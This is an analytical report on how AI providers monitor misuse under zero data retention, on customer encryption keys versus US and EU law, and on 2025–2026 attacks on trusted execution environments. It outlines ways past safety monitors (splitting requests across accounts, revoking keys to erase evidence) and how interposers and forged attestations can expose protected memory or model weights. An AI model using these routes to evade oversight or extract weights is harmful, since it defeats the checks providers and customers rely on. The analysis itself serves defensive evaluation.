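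On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that OpenAI said would monitor across interactions without giving staff access to the text. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which had much the same aim. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready.

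That waiver is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument. For almost three months, Anthropic retained nothing from some customers using models for which it had considered retention essential. The waiver even extends to the program for security professionals, where customers with an exemption can combine looser safeguards with ZDR for internal work. Anthropic may have reasonably judged that a large bank poses little risk. If so, the case for retention depends heavily on the customer, and a single rule for everyone was too broad.

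### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide. With storage in the customer's own cloud account, it works roughly like this:

1. Select. A classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule picks it. The system encrypts the prompt and the response.
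2. Store. It writes the encrypted record to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry that says where the record is, but no copy.
3. Compare. OpenAI's automated systems read related records together and look for patterns.
4. Report. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert.
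5. Respond. The customer investigates using its own records. OpenAI can act against the account without seeing the text, and the customer can choose to share text if it wants to appeal.

If the customer adds its own key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record, so the monitor also needs the customer's permission.

The selection step limits what PSP can catch. The announcement's argument rests on requests that look harmless one at a time, but a classifier is unlikely to refer these, so they would reach storage mostly through sampling. If OpenAI sampled 1 percent of traffic, an attack made up of 50 such requests would leave at least two records, the minimum for a comparison, only about 9 percent of the time. OpenAI may sample far more than that, or set its classifier to refer anything slightly odd, but its announcement gives neither the sampling rate nor the classifier's threshold.

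OpenAI also described a version in August that would store content on its own machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly called "Eyes Off". Under this option, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and nobody reviews them unless the law requires it. The entry does not mention a customer's key.

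OpenAI can end a customer's zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular model and move that customer to Private Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risk, it can instead impose "Safety Retention", which allows its staff to read content that classifiers flag. This power is sensible when a customer looks suspicious, but OpenAI promises written notice in advance, which gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop.

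### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

EFS reached its first customers in late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Pogorelec describes the release as a public beta for Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, with Microsoft's cloud to follow. Claude Enterprise was in Anthropic's September plan but isn't on Pogorelec's list. In early December, Anthropic's help pages still described general availability as upcoming.

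The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own Amazon or Google cloud account and can encrypt them with its own key. Automated systems scan them there for patterns across requests. When the systems find one, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the case and looks up the conversations itself. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the automated systems and the data stays in the cloud company's environment.

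Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a firm that uses EFS doesn't necessarily hold its own keys and has to check which options it has switched on. Under EFS, Anthropic's batch service also doesn't accept new jobs, and its hosted agents don't run.

Anthropic's API documentation from early December says flagged text can be kept for up to two years "even with ZDR". This doesn't fit with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copies once the data has moved to the customer's storage. Perhaps the two-year rule is left over from older arrangements, but a customer who cares about the difference should have its contract specify which rule applies.

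| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | PSP with customer storage | EFS with customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the stored text is | At Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Who controls the key | Anthropic, or the customer if it adds its own key | OpenAI, jointly with the customer if it adds its own key | The customer, if it chooses that option |
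| What reads the stored text | Classifiers, then approved staff after a flag | OpenAI's automated monitor | An automated monitor run by Anthropic or the cloud company |
| What the monitor reports | A flag to Anthropic | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | A Safety Case to the customer |
| Who reviews a flag | Anthropic's approved staff | The customer | The customer, if it chooses automated review |
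| What revoking the customer's key should do | Make stored text unreadable within about an hour, except text Anthropic has re-encrypted | Stop the monitor from reading stored records | Stop the monitor from reading stored records |

### What customers have to take on trust

Both PSP and EFS require a program on the provider's side to read plain text after the model has answered, with the promise that no person can read it. If an alert can have one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts, so each carries less than seven bits of information. That reveals almost nothing about a contract the program has read, but the program could send out much more if somebody changed its code.

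The trusted execution environments in the previous section could address this, because the customer's key management service (KMS) could release the key only to a monitor that an auditor had inspected. Neither company's announcement mentions such an arrangement. Gogia says in CBINEWS that such monitoring is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the hard part.

The announcements also don't give the length of the "rolling window" of traffic that Anthropic refers to. The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would accept a policy of one day. Neither announcement explains whether the monitor can compare records from different customers. An attacker with stolen credentials from five companies can split the work evenly among their accounts, and monitoring each company's records separately may find nothing.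 Combining the records would catch more, but a bank that insisted on custody of its data is unlikely to want it analysed together with a competitor's.

The conflict is most direct when a customer disables its key, because the monitor should then lose access to everything in storage. Neither announcement covers what happens to the customer's service at that point. The provider could stop answering requests, as Anthropic already does for Fable 5 when an organisation's retention settings don't meet its rule. Refusing requests would end any misuse still under way, but an attacker who had already finished could revoke the key to get rid of the evidence and lose nothing by it. OpenAI's index would show that records had existed, but not what was in them. A strict cut-off would also affect honest customers whose KMS had failed, because a monitor can't distinguish a fault from a deliberate revocation.

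### Who should read the flag

Someone has to check the monitor's flags, because most of them will be wrong. Suppose a million sessions include 20 cases of serious misuse, and the monitor catches 18 of them but also flags one in every thousand innocent sessions. It produces about 1,018 flags, of which fewer than 2 percent are real misuse. Anthropic writes that a human reviewer adds value by confirming misuse and clearing false alarms.

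Customers argue that their own staff should do the reviewing, because they are cleared to see the material and know what the company is doing. If a bank has hired testers to attack its own systems, its security team can close the resulting flag in a minute, but a reviewer at Anthropic would see what looks like a real attack. Large banks have also long monitored their employees, so they already have people to do the work.

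The obvious objection is that the customer may be the one misusing the model. A company set up as a front for criminals would receive its own alerts and learn from them what the monitor detects and misses. A dishonest employee on an honest company's security team could hide a case. Probably more often, nobody would read it. A small firm without a security team might turn on EFS because a client insisted, then leave Safety Cases unread in a storage folder.

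Defenders of custody have some good replies. The providers choose who is eligible, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* tells applicants that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and the provider can close an account without reading the text. This last point is stronger for OpenAI, which learns the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. In Anthropic's description, flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". The announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic also learns of a flag, or what it does if a customer ignores one. A provider that never hears about alerts can't tell a well-run customer from a negligent one, so it seems a custody scheme should at least send the provider a short signal.

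In August, Gogia wrote that OpenAI wanted the vendor to receive the alert and the customer to handle the case, while Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate. Anthropic announced EFS about a week later, and the two companies' designs are now similar. Gogia also notes that the work of investigating has moved to the customer.

Leaving reviews to the provider isn't safe either, because its own checks can fail unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing on platforms that Anthropic's contractors use to give feedback on models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but wrote that it expected "other, similar issues unknown to us" to be more likely as a result. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Although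 these were contractors' conversations rather than customer traffic, a company that can overlook a missing filter on that scale needs outsiders to check how it monitors customers.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Neither launch announcement gives a detection rate. Nobody can calculate one for the waiver period, because Anthropic kept no data from which to count the attacks that went undetected.

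Mock attacks would be a better test. An outside team could run campaigns that are each split across several sessions and accounts, then count how many are detected under three arrangements: checks on single requests only, 30 days of storage and review by the provider, and storage and review by the customer. If the provider's storage and review catch many more campaigns than single-request checks, the laboratories are right that they need to keep past traffic. The customers are right that holding the data themselves weakens detection little if their arrangement catches about as many campaigns as the provider's.

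The test has to be fairly large. If 80 of 100 campaigns were caught under provider custody and 70 of another 100 under customer custody, the ten-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance. With 400 campaigns in each group, the margin falls to about six points. Repeating the test with windows of 7, 30 and 90 days would show whether results at 30 days differ from those with a shorter or longer window.

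Mock campaigns wouldn't show how real customers respond to alerts, so the companies would have to publish what share of alerts customers open within a day or two, how many they confirm, and how many accounts the provider closes. An auditor should also try to read a stored record using an ordinary employee's access, and disable a test customer's key to see what the service does. Cases in which the customer was the culprit are the hardest to count, because that customer won't report itself. The companies could count at least some of them by comparing incidents reported by victims or police with the alerts their monitors had raised.

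## Whether a customer's key stops courts and governments

An American court can order an American AI company to hand over data, so a French hospital that stores chats with the company may want to hold its own key so that the company has nothing readable to give. A customer's key can achieve this for stored chats if the company can no longer decrypt them when it has to comply, but it does almost nothing for prompts that the model has yet to answer.

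### What the CLOUD Act requires

European buyers mention the CLOUD Act of March 2018 more than any other American law. An older law lets a judge issue a warrant for stored communications if there is probable cause to think they contain evidence of a crime. Microsoft argued that such a warrant did not reach its servers abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, Congress changed the law while the Supreme Court was preparing to settle the dispute. The statute, as printed in FindLaw's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, now requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

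Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, explains that control has therefore replaced location as the test. Storing data in Frankfurt doesn't protect the hospital if an American company can retrieve it. Buying from a European company may not be enough either. BSA, a software trade association, writes that the Act covers any communications or remote computing provider under US jurisdiction, wherever it is based. American law isn't unusual. The U.S. Department of Justice points out that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires every member state to have the same power over providers in its territory.

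The Act does not require companies to break encryption. The Justice Department's 2019 white paper calls it "encryption neutral", according to the law firm Willkie (2019). Another firm, HSF Kramer (2019), notes that the department admits the Act doesn't solve the problem encryption poses for police. A company that holds only ciphertext and cannot decrypt it can produce only ciphertext.

### When the provider can still use the key

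Customers who bring their own key to an AI provider usually give it standing permission to unwrap data encryption keys (DEKs) through their key management service (KMS). A prosecutor could argue that text the provider can read by sending one routine request is under its control. The provider could answer that the customer has the final say over each request. While the permission stands, the prosecutor's argument seems stronger, because an order to produce the text would only require the provider to do what its software already does in normal operation.

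The hospital can withdraw the permission in time only if it learns of the order, and American courts can forbid a provider to tell its customer. The KMS log may show an unusual burst of requests, but not the reason for them, and by then the provider may have saved the text under its own key. If a customer under US jurisdiction cuts off access after hearing of an investigation, a court might also treat that as obstruction.

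The company that runs the KMS is another possible target. If the hospital keeps its key encryption key (KEK) with Amazon, a court could order the AI company to hand over the ciphertext and Amazon to help decrypt it, since both are American. Amazon would have to override the hospital's policy, and it is uncertain whether a court could force it to. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order telling Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but it dropped the case after finding another way in, leaving open how far a court can make a company defeat its own security.

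If the hospital keeps the KEK in its own equipment, Amazon has no key to hand over. Investigators who cannot use the AI company's permission then have to approach the hospital, which can hire a lawyer and contest the demand. BSA argues that business customers are better placed to respond anyway, because cloud providers often know little about the data they handle. The most dependable legal benefit of holding a key may be that the customer is more likely to find out about a demand and have a chance to object.

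The table shows what a provider would probably be able to produce under each arrangement, given how the technology works.

| Arrangement | From stored chats | From new prompts, if a court orders the provider to save them |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's key | Readable text | Readable text |
| Customer's key, permission active | Readable text | Readable text |
| Customer's key, permission withdrawn | Ciphertext, once cached DEKs have expired | Nothing, if the service stops; otherwise readable text |
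| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Nothing | Readable text |
| Model on the customer's own computers, with no link to the provider | Nothing | Nothing |

### What European regulators accept

European privacy law lets organisations send personal data abroad only if it stays about as well protected as at home. In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for transfers to the United States. It also told organisations that rely on standard contracts to check whether foreign law undermines those contracts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how to check this in *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021).

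The EDPB accepts encryption as an effective safeguard for a backup stored abroad, under strict conditions. The exporter must encrypt the data before sending it. The algorithm must withstand the foreign government's codebreakers for as long as the data needs to stay secret, and the software must implement it correctly. Only the exporter, or someone it trusts in the European Economic Area (EEA) or in a country with equivalent protection, may control the keys.

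Customer-managed keys at an AI company don't meet these conditions, because the company itself encrypts the chats and can decrypt them. The customer may not even be able to keep the key in Europe. In June 2026, Anthropic offered customer-managed keys only in US regions, did all the encryption there, and did not yet support keys stored in the EU.

Live inference is even harder to protect. For a cloud service that needs data "in the clear", the EDPB says it is "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" against excessive government access. It adds that encrypting the data in storage and in transit is not enough if the provider has the keys. An ordinary language model service needs data in the clear, even if the customer holds the key to the stored copy.

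That finding is also limited to cases where the foreign government's powers go beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and where the law granting them applies to the transfer in practice. The EDPB's American example is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers intelligence gathering on foreigners abroad and does not require a separate warrant for each target. A company subject to it must turn over imported data in its possession, custody or control, and the EDPB thought this duty might extend to the encryption keys.

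The legal position has since changed. Elvinger Hoss' *EDPB Recommendations 01/2020 and 02/2020 on transfers of personal data* (2020), a law firm's summary that was later updated, cites the European Commission's July 2023 decision allowing transfers to American companies that self-certify under a new scheme. An exporter that relies on this decision doesn't have to assess American surveillance law for itself. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the decision by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed.

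The 2021 recommendations do not amount to a ban on American AI services. They still matter because the EDPB says that ordinary security duties may call for the same measures even when an adequacy decision covers the transfer. The Court of Justice also struck down both earlier transatlantic arrangements. If it struck down the current decision too, exporters relying on it would need another legal basis, and a customer's key for stored chats would still leave prompts readable.

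The EDPB does describe some ways to have data processed abroad without exposing anyone. The hospital could replace patients' names with codes and keep the list matching codes to names in its own country. This is acceptable only if the foreign authorities could not identify anyone by combining the data with what they already know. That is difficult to ensure for free text, since a prompt about a mayor with a rare disease can identify the mayor without a name. The EDPB also accepts splitting data among processors in different countries, if their governments don't collaborate to put it back together, but computing on split data is still too slow for large language models. The EDPB left room for new technology that avoids access to unencrypted data. Trusted execution environments are an obvious candidate, though regulators would have to decide whether they can rely on an American manufacturer's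 chip to keep out the American government.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

One of the broadest orders against an AI company came from a private lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers joined. The plaintiffs wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copied journalism, but OpenAI was deleting some of those answers under its normal rules.

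In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI resisted, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it had not said whether it would preserve those chats without an order. On 13 May Wang ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

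OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, as the court confirmed on 27 May, or ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities. API customers with ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their prompts. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

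Wang declined to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). The parties later settled that one issue. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from saving new chats as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving the output of accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever their users were.

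The preservation order gave the publishers no chats, but separate orders required OpenAI to hand some over. One covered 20 million conversations sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business (formerly Team) and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant conversations instead, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as reported in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

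In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Customer keys would have changed little for most of the people affected. OpenAI offers them only to business customers, so people with Free or Plus accounts couldn't have used them, and the order exempted Enterprise customers. Keys could have mattered for API customers who had their own key but no ZDR. OpenAI could have kept their ciphertext as ordered, and a customer who then revoked the key would have made it unreadable without OpenAI violating the order. But Wang issued the order to stop evidence from disappearing. If many customers had started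 revoking their keys, she might well have told OpenAI to save copies under its own key while it still could.

ZDR worked better than a key would have, but it is still a promise that a court may be able to override. Anthropic warns customers that even under ZDR, it may retain data where the law requires it. Wang's order covered logs that OpenAI already stored for a time before deleting them. An order to start recording prompts that a provider normally never stores would go further, but the provider would be technically able to obey it.

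### Sovereign services and sworn testimony

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to customers with these worries. Microsoft's expansion of these services on 20 October 2026 included customer-held encryption keys, European oversight of the people who operate the service, and AI that can run locally on disconnected systems, according to Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026). Two weeks earlier, in *Sovereign AI* (2026), Microsoft's head of public-sector sovereignty, Didier Ongena, had promised customers "control and choice".

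Microsoft's representatives were more cautious under oath. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France. The inquiry asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. The question concerned data from UGAP, the central buyer for French schools and town halls, according to heise's *Not sovereign*. Carniaux said, "No, I cannot guarantee" it, in the translation by All About Industries. ActuIA quotes another answer from the hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

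The promises and the testimony can both be true, because Microsoft can give customers real control over a key and still have to hand over whatever it can read. The testimony is the better evidence about legal compulsion, since the witness was under oath and conceding something that hurt his employer's sales. But he testified 16 months before the October expansion, and his general answer about French data doesn't establish what Microsoft could produce if a customer held the only key.

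Microsoft France also appeared before a 2026 Assemblée nationale inquiry, chaired by Latombe, into France's digital dependence. It said that resellers and integrators, not Microsoft, bid for French public contracts. This is unlikely to protect a town hall's data from a demand under the CLOUD Act, because the Act's reach depends on who controls the data, not on who signed the contract.

Disconnected operation offers the strongest protection of any feature in Microsoft's expansion against a court or government order to the provider. If the model runs on the customer's own computers with no outside link, Microsoft has no prompts to hand over and no way to fetch them. The customer still depends on Microsoft for software, and Frontier Research distinguishes between this kind of operational control and real independence from a supplier. Disconnected operation is also limited to models whose owners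 will let the weights leave their own data centres, which may rule out the most capable ones.

European lawmakers may exclude American providers from some work regardless of what the technology offers. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed on 3 June 2026, would sort cloud services into four tiers and set standards for sensitive government work that no US provider can legally meet because of the CLOUD Act, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). Heiber (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, objects that excluding American firms undermines the partnership on which transatlantic security rests. In November Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, reportedly told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and warned that the EU proposal and French certification rules could cost American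 firms government contracts (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access*).

The American objection is more convincing for storage than for AI. If a ministry encrypts its archive before upload and keeps the key in Paris, the storage company's nationality matters little for secrecy, but a model provider's nationality matters a great deal if the ministry sends the model readable prompts.

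### What a contested case could settle

The most useful evidence would be a published ruling on an order that a provider had fought because its customer held the key. Ideally, the customer would keep the key in its own equipment, and the provider would still have permission to use it. The court would then have to decide whether the provider controls text that it can read only with the customer's cooperation. It might also have to decide whether the provider must use its permission secretly and save readable copies of new prompts.

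Without waiting for a court, providers could publish how many orders they have received for customers with their own keys, and how often they handed over readable text, ciphertext or nothing. The EDPB already suggests that exporters ask for similar statistics in their contracts, including who made each request, on what legal basis, and how much the provider disclosed. It also suggests that the provider state whether the law stops it from answering in full, since secrecy orders may do so.

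If a provider had received only a few such orders, never having disclosed readable text would be weak evidence. After ten orders, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. After 100 orders, the upper limit would fall to about 3 percent. Even then, the figures would need to include how many orders the authorities had withdrawn after getting the same text from the customer.

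## Whether the hardware and services that guard keys can be broken

Every arrangement described so far depends on trusted hardware, whether the hardware security module (HSM) behind a key management service (KMS) or the trusted execution environment (TEE) that receives a data encryption key (DEK) after attestation. Since September 2025, researchers have published at least seven ways to break the TEEs in Intel's or AMD's server processors, and one of them needed only $159 in parts.

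None of the seven targets HSMs, but this is only limited reassurance. An HSM eventually has to unwrap the DEK for the server that decrypts the data, and in confidential computing that server is a TEE.

### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

A processor with a TEE encrypts what it writes to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. The modules plug into the motherboard, so someone who opens the machine can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and the processor. The interposer can record or interfere with everything that passes between them.

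Encryption should make the recording useless. But Intel and AMD chose a fast method whose result depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

*ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)*

The same data at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, where "yes" always becomes 7F and "no" always becomes C2. An observer who sends one request with a known answer learns which is which, and can read every later answer without the key. Software that signs documents can leak its private key in a similar way, because it looks up entries in a small table according to the key's digits.

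The processor also cannot verify that the data in memory is current, a property engineers call freshness. If a program changes a record from "allowed" to "denied" and an attacker stops the change from reaching the memory module, the old ciphertext stays there and still decrypts to "allowed".

Intel's older SGX for personal computers was stronger because, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), its encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up such protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

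### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two memory addresses refer to the same location, so an attacker can reach protected memory through an address that looks harmless. The team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but KU Leuven says the new weakness is in the hardware and has no easy fix.

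WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive eavesdropping attack. SecurityWeek reported that the attack extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The researchers then used forged attestations to obtain the keys to private data on two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret.

Much of the same group extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and called the result TEE.fail. An earlier study had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel rated it as fully trusted. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

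Stealing an attestation key does far more damage than reading one machine's memory. The thief can sign a statement that an approved program is running in a genuine TEE when it is running on an ordinary computer. A KMS that follows the release protocol correctly will then encrypt the DEK to the thief.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can forge an attestation without stealing a key. The attacker installs an interposer, which takes minutes, and does everything else in software. The interposer drops chosen memory writes, exploiting the lack of freshness. On Intel's TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted program, and the hardware signed it. They could also read another customer's memory, though they showed this only in TDX's default mode (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD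 SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

Three other attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes how an attacker can misdirect AMD's security processor during start-up so that it never sets up some critical protections. *SKYFALL* recovers data that protected virtual machines leave in an AMD processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. These attacks assume the attacker has privileged control of the host's software, which TEEs are supposed to withstand.

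| Attack | Processors | Access and equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Motherboard; under €50 | Protected memory, which on Intel can include attestation keys |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Memory modules; under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel Xeon (5th generation) and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 | Memory modules; under $1,000 | Attestation key on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD |
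| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Seed of the attestation keys |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit; $159 in parts | On TDX, forged attestation and protected memory |
| Mior, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | Protected memory, or forged attestation |
| SKYFALL | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | Data from protected virtual machines |

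### What followed for GPU attestation

Before a KMS releases a key to a machine with accelerators, it needs evidence from both the CPU and the accelerators. Asad and Grunseid describe a check for Nvidia's Blackwell systems that combines an Intel TDX attestation with a report from the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues got past this kind of check without breaking the GPU. They forged the processor's attestation with a stolen Intel key, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. One application they attacked, a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's check while running with no TEE protection. Users of such a service would believe that nobody could read their prompts, and a model owner would have delivered its weights to an unprotected machine.

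Nvidia also publishes a design for running proprietary models on customer-hosted machines. Its *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists denial as the outcome when evidence from the processor, GPU or firmware doesn't match the policy. A well-made forgery would match the policy, so this check wouldn't catch it. The design also includes a way to disable key release in an emergency, which helps once the model owner knows something is wrong.

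Genuine attestations can mislead users too, because they show that some genuine machine is running the right program but not that the user is connected to that machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could divert the connection, so that the user checked a legitimate server but encrypted data for a compromised one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

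### "Out of scope"

Neither AMD nor Intel disputes the physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) points to a 2021 paper in which it had already excluded them, and declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Intel keeps to that position for its newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that no update can change the encryption engine in chips it has already sold.

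Intel recommends an optional mode with integrity checks as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode is available on Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It is worth turning on, but De Meulemeester and colleagues write that it would not stop DDRop from forging an attestation for the attacker's own virtual machine.

The manufacturers disclosed this limit in their technical papers. But cloud companies offer confidential computing as protection even from themselves, and they have physical access to the servers. The limit also matters for the most dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's top two security levels require TEEs with protection against physical attacks, so by the manufacturers' account these processors don't qualify unless something else protects them from such attacks.

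### Who owns the building

The risk of physical attack depends on who can reach the server. In a large cloud company's data centre, a stranger would have to get past guards and biometric locks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual (a blockchain company that uses TEEs), argues that an interposer attack there is "loud" because several people would have to know about it and any of them might talk. The more likely attackers are a technician with access to the racks, a supplier who tampers with a memory module before delivery, or a government that compels the provider to help.

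If a bank mainly fears hackers who take over the provider's administrator accounts, a TEE in such a building still gives it most of the protection it wants, as long as the provider fixes the software flaws quickly. The TEE gives much less protection against the provider itself, because the bank has to rely on the provider's guards to stop the provider's technicians.

If a TEE runs on the customer's own premises, the customer's prompts are as safe as its server room, but the model owner's weights are poorly protected. The customer has the most to gain from copying the weights and can work on the machine unobserved, with no deadline. The model owner should assume that a determined customer can extract them for perhaps a thousand dollars and some skilled labour.

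Small hosting firms and volunteer networks are the hardest case, because neither the model owner nor the data owner may know who has access to the machine. Some blockchain networks used to admit any computer that produced a valid attestation. According to the essay, every network that responded publicly to the 2025 attacks either already had other admission controls or added some. Keeping the same secret at more sites also raises the risk of a leak. If 20 sites hold the same weights and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

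An ordinary attestation doesn't reveal where a chip is. Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro system, and Microsoft adds a certificate showing that a machine runs in its cloud. When the essay appeared, Google gave no such proof for its standard TDX machines, so the essay's author could have produced an identical-looking attestation from a machine in a basement. Google did sign attestations for Confidential Space, a more restricted service. Intel had by then published a way for any operator to sign for the processors it controls, but the tools were not yet available. *TEE Anchor* calls for endorsements that work across different makes of TEE. These signatures are useful, but a customer who relies on one is again trusting the operator.

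### Why old enclaves must lose access to keys

If a KMS policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can obtain a model's keys by breaking one old machine whose attestation still passes, rather than the newest server in a data centre. The attacker may be able to buy such a machine second-hand, extract its attestation key without time pressure, and then use that key to request the keys to a model that has never run on the machine.

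Manufacturers can revoke a stolen attestation key, but a verifier will keep accepting attestations signed with it until it gets the updated revocation list. TEE.fail included a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to refresh their copies. If a company downloads the list only once a month, a thief could keep using a revoked key against it for up to a month.

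AMD's Milan processors are harder to deal with because patching won't restore trust in a chip whose secret seed has leaked. AMD derives a different attestation key for each version of a chip's firmware, so a patched chip can normally prove that it has the patch. But someone with the seed can calculate the key for every version, including the patched one, and make a compromised chip appear up to date. If the model owner cannot tell which chips have leaked their seeds, the safe course is to stop releasing keys to any Milan chip, which may suddenly remove much of a provider's capacity.

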